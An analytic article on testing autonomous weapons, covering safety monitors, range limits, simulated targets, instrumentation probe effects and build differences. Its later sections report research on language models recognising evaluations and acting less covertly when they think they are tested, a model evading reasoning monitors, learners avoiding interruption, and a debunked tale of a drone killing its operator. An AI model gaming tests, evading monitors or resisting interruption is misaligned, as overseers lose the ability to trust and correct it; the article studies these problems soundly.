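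The aircraft differs from an uncrewed weapon in other ways besides carrying a safety pilot. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A can fly live air-to-air engagements but does not include real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents or missions other than air combat.

Little is public about how often or why safety pilots have taken over from AI agents. An outsider could learn little from the number alone, because a pilot might take over when the agent had misjudged a closing distance or when the aircraft was low on fuel. Pilots may also step in earlier or later than a formula would, which makes flights harder to compare. To judge what the agent would have done alone, an outsider would need the reason for each takeover and the commands the agent was requesting at the time.

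*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of a software monitor, called Guardrails, on the same aircraft. Guardrails blends a pilot's commands with those of a backup controller as the aircraft nears a limit. It completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. This is good evidence that a monitor can work on a fast jet. But a human was giving the commands, so the flights could not show whether an AI agent would come to depend on Guardrails.

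Some tests use both a monitor and a safety pilot. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes the safety of a flight test in which a neural network controls a wingman aircraft. The monitor prevents collisions, and the safety pilot is "the last line of safety". The analysis covers only the flight test, which the paper describes as a subset of what an operational system would require, so its conclusions can't carry over to a wingman with no pilot on board.

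### What the Pentagon's guidebook lists

The Department of Defense advises American test teams on monitors in chapter 5.5.2 of its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025). The chapter describes run-time assurance as a "wrapper" around the software under test that can intervene and guide the system to a safe condition. It warmly recommends the method and refers readers to the 2015 paper on TACE.

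The chapter lists five costs:

- a more complex system;
- the computing needed to process and analyse data in real time;
- the difficulty of defining safety boundaries;
- the overhead of observing software as it runs;
- extra work to verify and validate the monitor.

They do not include masking or dependence. The department advises programmes to keep the monitors' overhead low "particularly when monitors are deployed with the system", so it recognises that some monitors stay with the fielded system and others may not, but it treats the difference as a matter of computing load.

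The department says that monitors let teams explore unusual cases safely and so broaden test coverage without increasing risk. This is true of the weapon and monitor together but only partly true of the weapon alone, because the monitor is likely to be choosing the commands in the most dangerous cases. In the same chapter, the department recommends comprehensive logs of performance, events and anomalies, but it does not specifically recommend recording the commands the weapon requested alongside those it executed. A team could therefore follow the advice and still be unable to tell whether the monitor had corrected a slightly wide turn or stopped a drone from heading for the next valley.

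## What do range limits and simulated targets leave untested?

Unlike a safety monitor, which corrects a weapon's bad decisions, range restrictions keep some decisions from arising. Range staff hold the weapon inside a boundary, limit jamming, clear people off the ground, remove the explosive and cap the number of weapons in the air. Even if the software is exactly what users will receive, the test may have covered only the easier part of its job. Test teams often fill the gaps with computer-generated targets, but these leave out other things.

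### Boundaries

A drone that flies at 50 metres per second for three hours covers 540 kilometres. On a square range 20 kilometres across, it has to turn back about every seven minutes, and it soon runs out of new ground to search.

A longer search gives the software more chances to make a mistake. If it mistakes a harmless object for a target once in every 500 square kilometres of new ground, on average, and these mistakes are scattered at random, the expected number over the 400-square-kilometre range is 0.8. The chance of seeing none is then e^−0.8, or 45 percent. A wartime search of 5,000 square kilometres would produce about ten mistakes. Flying over the range again adds little, because it tests the software on the same rocks and sheds that it got right the first time.

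Range boundaries also cut pursuits short. If a target vehicle drives off, its operator must turn back before the edge, or the safety officer must end the run. The team can't learn how far the weapon would have followed, or whether it would have switched to a similar vehicle after losing the first one behind a building.

American test ranges lack space even for existing weapons. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, wrote in its *Test and Evaluation Resources* for fiscal year 2025 that American and enemy systems "far exceed" the airspace available on open-air ranges. It asked for more airspace and for long overland corridors ending in impact areas on land. Testers can fly long-range missiles over the ocean, but according to the 2024 edition, those flights don't produce the needed data on damage to realistic targets at full range. Flight International reports that the AARGM-ER's range and capabilities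 are also too much for the infrastructure of most test ranges.

### Jamming

GPS jamming reaches beyond the edge of a test range, and airliners use GPS too. In 2024 DOT&E reported a shortfall in the ability to jam and spoof GPS (send false signals) often and on several ranges at once. It said this was "at times due to FAA regulations", which govern US civil aviation.

A short period of jamming can miss faults that a long one would reveal. Without GPS, a weapon can estimate its position from its accelerometers. A constant error *b* in an accelerometer makes that estimate wrong by roughly ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. If *b* is 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of gravity, the error in position is 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. If the range has permission to jam for only a minute, the team won't find out that the weapon attacks the wrong building after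 ten minutes.

Some of these limits come from equipment shortages or secrecy rather than safety. In 2024 no American range had enough emitters to reproduce an advanced enemy's radar, GPS and data-link jammers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared 'Effective'* reports that testers could not push the fighter's electronic warfare equipment to its limits, partly because the Air Force did not want to reveal in the open air what the equipment could do.

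Testers can simulate the loss of a signal without transmitting anything. *Experiences in Testing Autonomous Systems* (D'Amico and Young, 2018) includes simulated loss of communications and GPS in its plan for a test system. This is a fair test of what the software does once it detects the loss of GPS, but a weaker test of spoofing, where the danger is that the receiver accepts a false position and the software never detects the error.

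### Cleared ground

The rate at which a weapon attacks civilians is how often it encounters them multiplied by how likely it is to attack in each encounter. Range staff rightly keep civilians away during tests, so the rate there is zero however likely the weapon is to attack. A test record with no civilian casualties is therefore almost no evidence about whether the weapon would attack civilians it encountered.

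Clearing a range normally hides how a missile behaves when another ship is near its path, but an accident in December 1988 showed it. A US Navy fighter fired a practice Harpoon, an anti-ship missile with its own radar seeker, at a target ship on a closed range off Hawaii. Instead, the missile homed on the *Jagvivek*, an Indian-registered freighter. It carried no explosive, but it tore into the ship near the radio room and killed a crewman. In the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988), the Navy said the freighter had entered restricted waters and was close enough to the missile's path for the seeker to guide on it. The captain said he had followed a course the Navy gave him, and that 40 minutes before the impact the range had told him he was clear.

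Whoever was right about the course, the seeker did not reject a merchant ship. If the freighter had been elsewhere, the missile would probably have gone on to the target ship, and the Navy would have had no reason to ask what else the missile might have hit.

Range rules protect friendly forces in the same way. DOT&E reported in 2024 that aerial targets may not fly directly at crewed Navy ships, or close enough to test the ships' defences realistically. The Navy therefore uses a decommissioned destroyer that it operates by remote control. Testers of an autonomous weapon could also put uncrewed friendly vehicles in its path. Soldiers and civilians on foot are harder to simulate, because a dummy doesn't run for cover or try to surrender.

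### Inert warheads

The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an American anti-tank bomb, releases ten submunitions, each with four projectiles that use infrared sensors to detect vehicles. During development, the detonation of one warhead often set off nearby warheads too early, according to GAO's *Munitions Procurement* (1991). By May 1991 the Air Force had completed 49 tests, 36 of them with live warheads. The other 13 were a sensible way to check how the submunitions deployed, but a programme that used only inert warheads could not have found this fault.

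A group of autonomous weapons could have similar trouble without any warhead going off early. The first explosion produces smoke, heat and debris, and the other weapons must recognise that the target is destroyed and choose another. If the warheads are inert, the target still looks intact, so a second drone's attack on it may be either an error or a correct response to its sensor data.

On some ranges, a computer determines who has been hit. A method called Open-Air Battle Shaping combines the tracks of real aircraft and ground systems with modelled weapons, then removes those that have been hit from the exercise in real time. This lets crews fight a whole mission without firing a weapon. But an autonomous weapon that is notified of its target's death hasn't had to judge the damage itself.

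In tests, the Navy usually sets an unarmed torpedo to pass safely above or below the target submarine, so it can't evaluate the torpedo's final approach to the hull. In 2024 and 2025, the Navy was looking into using old submarines as targets that torpedoes could hit.

### Caps on numbers

Each extra weapon on a range needs radio frequencies, tracking, and a way to stop it. In 2025 DOT&E recommended investing in test environments where several uncrewed systems could operate together, with safe space, allocated spectrum and recording instruments. The largest Golden Horde test released six bombs from two aircraft.

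Small groups have few interactions. A group of *n* weapons contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so six weapons form 15 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. A larger group may fill its radio channels, so that messages arrive late and two weapons choose the same target. One weapon's mistaken report can also spread to many others. Testers can't find such faults by running a six-weapon test more often.

### How a synthetic target reaches a real vehicle

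A live-virtual-constructive test mixes real vehicles (live) with simulators run by people (virtual) and entities generated by computer (constructive). D'Amico and Young list the main parts: a generator of synthetic forces, models of the vehicle's sensors, and a wireless link that stimulates the vehicle and monitors its response. TACE, the system with the Watchdog monitor, connects such parts. A test with a real drone and a synthetic tank might run like this:

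1. The force generator places a tank on a digital map of the range and drives it along a road.
2. The drone reports its true position and heading over the link.
3. The sensor model calculates whether the drone's camera could see a tank from there.
4. If it could, the link sends the drone's autonomy software a detection in the format that its own camera system would use.
5. The drone turns towards the tank, the tank may react, and the cycle repeats.

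The drone flies in real wind, and nobody is in the tank to be hurt. The U.S. Army is developing this kind of test across linked ranges because it says physical ranges alone can't affordably provide the necessary scale and complexity.

Testers can insert a simulated target at several points between the weapon's sensor and its decision, and inserting it later bypasses more of the weapon.

| What the test supplies | What still works as in combat | What the test bypasses |
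|---|---|---|
| A scene projected onto the sensor | Sensor, image processing, classifier, choice of target | Real objects, weather and backgrounds |
| A synthetic image sent to the processor | Image processing, classifier, choice of target | The sensor, including its noise, vibration and dirt |
| A finished detection, such as "tank, 3 km north-east" | Choice of target and manoeuvre | Sensor, raw image and classifier |
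| A report from another vehicle | Cooperation and choice of target | All of the weapon's own sensing |

If testers feed the drone a finished detection of a simulated target, its camera may be looking at empty sand throughout the attack. The team learns how the drone responds to a correctly identified tank, but not whether its classifier would mistake a bus for one.

Engineers can program the sensor model to make errors, but they have to know what kind. Suppose a classifier mistakes a bus for a tank in 10 percent of images, and the drone attacks only if it classifies the target as a tank in five images in a row. If the model scatters the errors at random, the chance of misclassifying a bus in five images in a row is 1 in 100,000. Real errors often come from the object itself, for example because a bus has an unusual shape or is covered in camouflage netting. If the classifier mistakes the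 same tenth of buses for tanks in every image, the drone will attack a tenth of the buses. The error rate per image is 10 percent in both cases, so matching that figure would not make the simulation realistic.

### A target with a beacon

A physical target can also make a weapon's task too easy. The US Ground-based Midcourse Defense system launches interceptors at long-range missiles. Each interceptor releases a kill vehicle, which uses its own sensor to find the warhead in space and destroys it by crashing into it.

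In the early tests, the mock warhead carried a C-band transponder, a radio beacon that replies to radar signals. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2004) explains that a range radar in Hawaii tracked the beacon, in place of a radar that the finished system would use in the middle of the missile's flight. The testers relied on the beacon because they had no other way to track the target accurately enough to run the test.

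The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Assessment* says that testers used data from the beacon or from a GPS receiver on the mock warhead to launch the kill vehicle almost straight at its target, so it needed little manoeuvring to hit. The organisation is a long-standing critic of the programme, but GAO agrees that the beacon was artificial and that DOT&E had singled it out. The kill vehicle still had to use its own sensor to find and hit a small object in space. The successful intercepts were therefore good evidence that it could complete the final approach from a favourable start, but they did little to show that the whole system could provide such a start against an enemy's missile.

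Other test conditions were favourable too. Testers always launched targets from California and interceptors from Kwajalein in the Pacific, which kept closing speeds low and interceptor flights short. DOT&E was also concerned that testers knew the physical properties of every target object in advance with unrealistic accuracy. In fly-by tests in 1997 and 1998, the sensor could not tell some objects from the mock warhead, and the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) reports that the later intercept tests used decoys that were easy to distinguish.

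A decoy may have kept one test from failing. In October 1999, a pointing error initially kept the kill vehicle from detecting its target, but it detected a large balloon flying with the target and used that to find the warhead. DOT&E, as quoted by Mostly Missile Defense (2013), was uncertain whether the kill vehicle could have hit the warhead without the balloon.

In February 2004 GAO reported that the Missile Defense Agency planned to stop relying on the beacon for tracking in a test due that summer. The agency was to begin fielding the system by September. At the time of the report, none of the components it would field had flown in a test in the configuration planned for deployment.

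### What the test office has counted

Each year DOT&E judges whether the operational and live-fire testing of the systems it reports on was adequate. The figures for 2016 to 2024 come from DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal year 2024, and the 2025 figures come from the following year's annual report.

| Fiscal year | Systems judged | Adequate | Partially adequate | Not adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
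| 2016–2023 | 252 | 167 (66%) | 61 (24%) | 24 (10%) |
| 2024 | 28 | 18 (64%) | 4 (14%) | 6 (21%) |
| 2025 | 26 | 16 (62%) | 6 (23%) | 4 (15%) |

Throughout the period, about a third of the systems had less than adequate testing. The share judged not adequate was higher in 2024 and 2025 than before, but that share is based on only ten systems across those two years.

DOT&E listed "safety restrictions" among the test limitations in both 2024 and 2025, but it did not say how many tests they affected or how badly. The causes of inadequate or partly adequate testing in 2024 included early termination of tests. In 2025 they included range and instrumentation limits that prevented realistic testing, and the use of test systems that did not represent the fielded ones, which is the configuration gap. Other causes, such as fielding a system before any operational test, were unrelated to range safety.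 DOT&E also oversees trucks and medical-records software, so these are not failure rates for autonomous weapons.

Inside Defense, a trade news service, reported that a DOT&E study had found no national range ready to test fully autonomous or AI systems realistically, and that testers were turning to portable test kits. Part of DOT&E's job is to argue for spending on ranges, so it is likely to emphasise shortages, but some of its complaints are specific enough to check.

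In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), and staffing had recovered only to 45 by September. The number of systems the office judged barely fell in fiscal 2025, but most of that year had passed before the cuts took full effect.

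### Checking the simulation against live flights

The case for simulation is strong when the alternative is no test. Engineers can put a simulated weapon over a crowded street, jam every signal it uses, or fly a hundred copies together. In the *Director's Introduction* to DOT&E's 2024 report, the acting director credited the Joint Simulation Environment, a military flight simulator, with making adequate testing of the F-35 fighter possible. Testers used it to run scenarios with dense enemy defences that they could not have completed in the open air. DOT&E also expects simulation to speed up testing of autonomous vessels, because safety limits and the slow pace of operations make it hard to build confidence from live tests alone.

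Engineers can check a simulation by predicting the result of a flight under conditions the range allows, then flying the real weapon and comparing. If the predictions match the results across a good spread of conditions, engineers can reasonably rely on the simulation for conditions slightly outside that spread.

The check on a simulation gets weaker as its conditions move further from those flown on the range, and the dangerous conditions are often the furthest away. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon is a mild example. The Air Force tested it mainly at low altitude and high speed, where it worked best, and planned to use a model to cover the full requirement of 200 to 20,000 feet and 200 to 700 knots. According to GAO, simulations showed that the weapon generally became less effective at higher altitudes and lower speeds. The programme office said the weapon would still meet its requirement on average,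 but that average depended on the model at the altitudes and speeds with the fewest live tests.

There may also be too few live flights to check the simulation. Even if ten flights all match their predictions, the simulation could still be wrong about one flight in four, because a simulation with that error rate would match all ten about 5 percent of the time (0.74¹⁰). Programmes also don't always fund these checks. In 2025 DOT&E rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy because there weren't enough resources to validate their models.

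Models of the enemy are another weakness. DOT&E reported in both years that adversaries were developing weapons faster than the Pentagon could produce validated models of those weapons. Recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence community had validated.

If a live drone receives its targets from the same sensor model that the simulation uses, comparing the live flight with the simulation checks how the drone flies and how its software chooses among targets. Any error in the sensor model affects both, so their results can agree even when the model is wrong. To check the classifier, the team needs live flights in which the camera looks at real vehicles, including some that only resemble targets.

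## Can test equipment and test software change the behaviour they record?

Test software can change a weapon's behaviour even when the simulated target is perfectly realistic, because delivering the target and recording the response take time. An autonomous weapon's steps are timed in milliseconds, so if the software delays one, the weapon may act late or do two things in a different order. The log will then accurately record behaviour that the fielded weapon wouldn't show.

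Test equipment and test software can change the behaviour they record. Engineers call this the probe effect, which Watson's Cambridge University lecture *Kernels and Tracing* (2022) defines as an unintended change in a system's behaviour caused by measuring it.

### A 20-millisecond cycle

Suppose a drone's control software has to send a new steering command every 20 milliseconds. The fielded build takes 17 milliseconds to read the sensors and work out the command. The test build also writes a log, which takes another 4 milliseconds, so it misses every deadline by 1 millisecond.

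The effect of a missed deadline depends on the design. If the software starts each cycle as soon as the last one ends, it sends about 48 commands a second instead of 50, which may not matter. If it has to wait for the next 20-millisecond mark, it sends only 25, and a drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 2 metres between commands instead of 1. Some systems treat a missed deadline as a fault and restart the computer. Testers could spend weeks on a problem that occurs only during testing.

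The misses may also be intermittent. If the computing takes 14 milliseconds over empty ground and 17 in a crowded scene, the test build, which adds 4 milliseconds, takes 18 and 21. It fails only in the crowded scene, so the testers could easily blame the targeting software.

Logging can also hide a fault. Suppose one part of the software stores the position of the chosen target, and another part reads it to steer. The drone switches from a target 1,000 metres east and 2,000 metres north to one 1,400 metres east and 2,300 metres north. The software updates the east figure first and the north figure a moment later. If the steering software reads the position between these updates, it gets 1,400 east and 2,000 north, and the drone heads for a spot 300 metres south of the new target. In the test build, logging delays the reading by 4 milliseconds, which gives the software time to update both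 figures, so the fault appears only after someone removes the logging.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which operation finishes first. *Tracing and its observer effect on concurrency* investigates how recording changes the order of tasks in programs that do several things at once. According to the study, the change could even cause deadlock, in which tasks wait for each other indefinitely, and engineers pay too little attention to how evenly the extra work of recording is spread. That fits the example above, in which a delay to only one of the software's two parts changed their order. A delay to both might have left it unchanged.

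### How large is the probe effect?

The effect of recording on a program ranges from negligible to overwhelming, depending on what the engineers record and how often it happens. Watson timed a simple copying program that took about 0.21 seconds. Counting the operating system's memory allocations made no detectable difference, since there were only six. Counting the locks and unlocks of shared data, about 170,000 in all, made the program take 109 percent longer. Recording the chain of function calls behind each lock added more than 600 percent to the running time. Watson chose the program to show a large effect, so these figures are near the worst case.

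Good tools can interfere much less. In *ros2_tracing*, Bédard, Lütkebohle and Dagenais (2022) measured how much tracing delays messages in ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software. With all the recording points switched on, messages took an average of 0.0033 milliseconds longer to arrive. The drone in the example could easily tolerate that. But an average can hide a few long delays, and whether a control system meets its deadlines depends on the longest delay.

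Recording can also use up a network's capacity. In ROS 2, the parts of a robot's software exchange messages by subscribing to each other's data. A standard recording tool subscribes as well, so the sender must transmit a second copy. Yu, Choi and colleagues measured how many messages the original receiver then lost (*ros2probe*, 2026). "Reliable" delivery in the table means the sender retransmits lost messages.

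| Data sent | Link | Delivery | Lost with no observer | Lost while measuring one message rate | Lost while recording everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera, 147 megabits per second | Wired | Reliable | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Depth camera, 147 megabits per second | Wireless | Reliable | 1.8% | 41.8% | 41.8% |
| 3D scan, 435 megabits per second | Wired | Reliable | 0% | 12.3% | 19.3% |
| Full self-driving workload, 830 megabits per second | Wired | No retransmission | 0% | 38.5% | 75.5% |

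In the last row, the wired link was overloaded because measuring the rate of the largest data stream raised the load from 830 to about 1,265 megabits per second, and the link could carry only about 940. When the link had spare capacity, as in the first row, the tools did no harm.

The recordings were also misleading about which messages had been lost. Yu and colleagues deliberately dropped 10 percent of the messages on a link. The robot's receiver lost 9.2 percent and the recorder lost 11.1 percent, so the recorded loss rate was about right. But they lost different messages, because each had its own copy of the data. Only 9 percent of the messages the receiver lost were also missing from the recording. After an accident with a weapon built this way, investigators might find an order to hold fire in the log and conclude that the weapon had fired despite receiving it, when the order had never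 reached its targeting software.

Yu and colleagues were promoting their own tool, which copies packets as they arrive, without subscribing. It caused no measurable extra loss and identified every message the receiver missed. It used some processing power and memory on the receiving computer, so it would not have solved the drone's 4-millisecond problem if the drone had no spare processor.

### Leaving the recorder in

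Engineers can avoid the probe effect by keeping the recording software in the product, so that the tested and fielded versions run at the same speed. The engineers of Mars Pathfinder, the NASA lander that reached Mars in 1997, did this on purpose. *What Really Happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997), written by the leader of the flight software team, describes how it helped them.

Pathfinder's computer ran on a 125-millisecond cycle. In each cycle, one task distributed data from the instruments, and another then scheduled the next round. If the scheduling task detected that the first had not finished, it reset the computer. This happened on Mars, and each reset prevented the rest of that day's planned activities.

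The problem began when a low-priority weather task locked a shared resource that the distributor needed. Before the weather task could release the lock, several medium-priority tasks took over the processor. The distributor had a higher priority than all of them, but it had to wait for the weather task, which was waiting for them.

On Earth, the team ran the same software through the same activities and reproduced the reset in less than 18 hours. The trace recorder was already in the code, so they didn't have to change the software and risk shifting the timing that caused the fault. They fixed the fault by turning on a setting that gives a low-priority task the priority of whichever task it is blocking.

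The team had the same build but still did not find the fault before launch. They had seen a reset before the landing but could not reproduce it. The fault appeared only under heavy load, and their tests had assumed lower data rates and less scientific activity than the lander achieved on Mars.

The method also works on larger systems. Sundmark, Thane and colleagues (2003), in *Replay Debugging of Complex Real-Time Systems*, added recorders to an ABB industrial robot with about 2.5 million lines of code and to a Saab system that warns military pilots of radars. They judged the slowdown and the amount of data recorded acceptable, and designed the recorders to stay in permanently. The Saab trial was smaller, covering about 20 of the system's 90 tasks.

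### When the builds differ

A test build usually differs from the fielded one in more than its recording code. Engineers often use different settings for testing in the compiler, the program that turns source code into processor instructions. These settings can make the program slower, arrange its memory differently or change the order of its operations. A NASA tutorial on testing aircraft software (2001) gives the example of a line of code that calls two functions, the second of which works properly only if the first has already run. The compiler happens to put them in the right order. When engineers insert recording code, the compiler reverses the order and the program fails, even though the recording code is correct and the processor has time to spare. A fault like this could also stay hidden in the test build and appear only in the fielded version.

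Debug switches cause similar problems. Programmers often write checks that run in the test build but not in the release build. If a check also performs a necessary action, such as loading the list of protected sites, the release build will skip that action too. Limits can also be left in or removed by mistake. A fielded weapon that still has the test range's target list may fail to attack a real target, and one that has lost its speed limit may manoeuvre in ways that nobody has tested. Loading the wrong software version is an ordinary mistake, as the first Golden Horde flight showed.

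A neural network can also behave differently on the weapon than it did in development. Developers typically train a network with 32-bit numbers, then round them to 8 bits so that the network fits on a small on-board processor. Eight bits allow only 256 values, so if the network's weights run from −1 to 1, the steps between values are about 0.008. The rounding is usually harmless, but it can change a close decision, and the errors can add up through many layers.

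Overall accuracy can hide changes in a classifier's behaviour after compression. Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 test images right. After compression, it gets 20 of those wrong and 20 of its earlier mistakes right. Its accuracy is still 95 percent, but 40 answers have changed. If most of the new mistakes are buses classified as tanks, the compressed network is more dangerous. Testers can find these changes by running both versions on the same images and examining every image on which they differ.

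Retraining is riskier than compression. Training twice on the same data can produce different models, and the Department of Defense tells operational testers to allow for this. A programme that retrains its network for the fielded version should therefore treat the result as a new model, even if the data and settings are the same.

### What the rules say about instrumented code

Civil aviation has long had a way to deal with test-only code. DO-178C, the standard developers generally follow to get airborne software approved, requires them to measure how much of the code their tests exercise. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Developers typically take this measurement on a copy of the source code with recording calls added, according to *DO-178C & Structural Coverage Analysis*, a page by LDRA, which makes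 testing tools.

Developers who add measuring code to a copy of the software still have to show that the copy behaves like the original. In its 2001 tutorial, written for the previous edition of the standard, NASA says it is essential to show that the added code "does not conceal or introduce an error". Developers usually run the same tests on both versions and compare the results. NASA's engineers also want to know whether the added code changes the outcome of time-critical calculations, pushes the program across a memory boundary, or requires a different compiler or processor.

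Tools that measure test coverage also need checking. In *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study*, Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues (2007) counted 31 commercial ones, many of which insert recording code. They tried a prototype set of checks on three tools and found anomalies in all three. The anomalies were in how the tools measured coverage, so they don't show that the tools changed the software's behaviour.

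Comparing two builds is harder for an autonomous weapon than for an autopilot. Two flights are never identical, so a difference between them might come from the wind rather than the build. Engineers can get a cleaner comparison on the bench by feeding the same recorded sensor data to both builds at the original speed. They would also have to compare the timing of the outputs, since two builds can send the same commands in the same order and still differ by a few crucial milliseconds.

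Rules for weapon software tend to favour removing test code. The US military's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010) advises that operational software should contain only the features the system needs, and that the version users load should contain no unused executable code. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends a test interface that lets testers alter sensor readings, inject faults and override the control software. There is good reason to remove such functions from a fielded weapon, because an accident or an enemy could trigger them.

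But removing code creates a new build, and the old test results may not apply to it. The case for keeping a passive recorder is much stronger than the case for keeping a command that overrides the steering. If the programme makes the recorder a documented requirement, as the Pathfinder team in effect did, it is no longer unused code and can stay without breaking the rule. The team should remove the override, then repeat the tests that its removal could affect.

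### Recording the reasons for a decision

In chapter 5.5.1 of the guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends a more ambitious kind of recording called cognitive instrumentation. Engineers build in tools that record what the autonomous system perceived, how it represented its surroundings and how it arrived at a plan. If a drone attacks the wrong vehicle, engineers might be able to tell from the record whether a coding error, a weak algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor was the cause. The department wants the tools to work in operation as well as in testing, which would help keep the test and operational builds alike.

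The department lists four drawbacks:

- more complicated testing, which calls for special tools and expertise;
- more data than the team can easily manage;
- records that may still not explain the behaviour, especially that of AI components;
- the cost of designing and building the tools.

The list surprisingly omits timing, even though the department warns about overhead in the next chapter, on safety monitors, and cognitive instrumentation could easily record more than a monitor does. A single uncompressed colour camera image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is about 6.2 megabytes. Saving one every 20-millisecond cycle would produce about 311 megabytes a second, before adding any data on how the software made its decisions. A team that followed the chapter closely could therefore build an informative recorder that slowed the weapon down.

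The department also acknowledges that the method lacks resources. Cognitive instrumentation is probably best seen as a good aim for new designs, whose engineers can reserve processor time for it from the start. Adding it to a finished weapon just before a range test would be much more likely to disturb the weapon's timing.

### Accidental signs of a test

Test equipment can change a weapon's behaviour by taking up time, memory or radio capacity. A learned system could also use the equipment as a cue. A test range has distinctive features, such as a continuous termination signal, a familiar stretch of desert and target vehicles always parked in the open. If one of these coincided with a certain behaviour in training, the system may have learned to associate the two.

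Suppose developers collect half of their training images at a test range with pale sand, where every vehicle is a legitimate target, and the other half in towns, where most vehicles are not. The network may learn to classify any vehicle on pale sand as a target. It would then do very well on the range because it relies on the sand to identify targets. This differs from dependence on a safety monitor because the network's own output changes with the surroundings, even if there is no monitor.

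Medical researchers have found this kind of shortcut. *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from. This was a useful clue because pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than others, and the networks often did worse on images from a hospital they had not trained on.

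Weapon developers publish too little about their training data for outsiders to look for similar shortcuts. The developers can check by changing only the suspected clue. They might replay recorded flights with the termination signal removed from the inputs, or put the same vehicles on different ground. Flying at an unfamiliar range is a broader check, but a poor result there could have many causes.

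### Software designed to recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests. In an official test, the car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a set pattern of speeds. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in September 2015 that the software detected tests using the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure. When these matched a test, the emissions controls worked fully. On the road, the software made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

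The deception worked because the test was predictable. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by attaching portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads, which required no knowledge of the software.

A weapons contractor could do something similar, with more clues to choose from. The software could check whether the weapon was inside the coordinates of a known range, or whether a telemetry kit had replaced the warhead. A contractor paid for passing a test has a motive to cheat, although the penalty for discovery would be severe. The problem could also start without fraud, if an engineer added a cautious "range mode" to satisfy the safety office and later staff forgot that the good test results came from it. The buyer's best protection is access to the source code, along with some tests whose place and conditions the contractor can't predict.

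### Models that reason about being tested

Large language models can recognise a test without being programmed or trained to look for a particular sign. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group.

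*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers studied covert actions, such as a model secretly withholding information from its users. Training greatly reduced these actions, but the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers manipulated this awareness, they found that it made covert actions less common, while its absence made them more common. Part of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models thought they were being tested.

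The problem has persisted in newer models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, released that month. OpenAI found that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Researchers often look for test recognition in a model's written reasoning, so a model that can evade such monitors may also recognise tests without researchers noticing.

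These findings have little bearing on most autonomous weapons. A missile seeker or a drone's target classifier is typically a much smaller network that turns sensor data into a label, a track or a steering command. It can pick up an accidental clue, but it has no general knowledge of tests or why people run them. The findings would matter for a weapon that used a language model to interpret orders or plan a mission. The model's input might show that the warhead was missing, the targets had serial numbers and the mission area was in Nevada. Testers would have no AI-specific procedure to follow, because Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI.

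### Learning from interruptions

Test equipment can also shape a system that is still learning. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked whether a system trained by reward would learn to avoid being interrupted, and found that it depends on how the system learns.

Suppose a drone in training can approach a target by a route near the range boundary, for a reward of 10, or by a detour, for a reward of 7. On the boundary route, a safety operator steps in half the time and makes it fly home, for a reward of 0. Two standard learning methods value the boundary route differently:

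- Q-learning values a situation by the best action available in it. The best action near the boundary is to carry on, so the route is worth 10 and the drone prefers it.
- Sarsa values a situation by the action that actually follows. Half the time that is flying home, so the route is worth only 5 and the drone takes the detour.

The drone trained with Sarsa will still take the detour in combat, where nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning avoids this bias under certain conditions, including that the system keeps exploring and is not interrupted too often to learn. They also showed that a simple change to Sarsa removes the bias.

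The proof covers interruptions that temporarily replace the system's action, but a flight termination system destroys the drone. If training records the destruction as a run that ended with no reward, Q-learning will also value the boundary route at 5. Developers therefore have to decide how to record an interrupted run, as well as which learning method to use. None of this applies to a weapon whose network is fixed before it reaches the range, since it learns nothing there.

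The result may help explain why PPO agents came to depend on a safety monitor more often than SAC agents did in the study of 880 simulated agents, since PPO resembles Sarsa in this respect. But a monitor's corrections differ somewhat from an operator's interruptions.

### The drone that did not attack its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described to a conference in London a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites but needed its operator's approval for each attack. When the operator refused, he said, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

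No such simulation took place. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reports that Hamilton told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which organised the conference, that he had misspoken. He said he had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military, and that the Air Force had "never run that experiment". An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run such a simulation.

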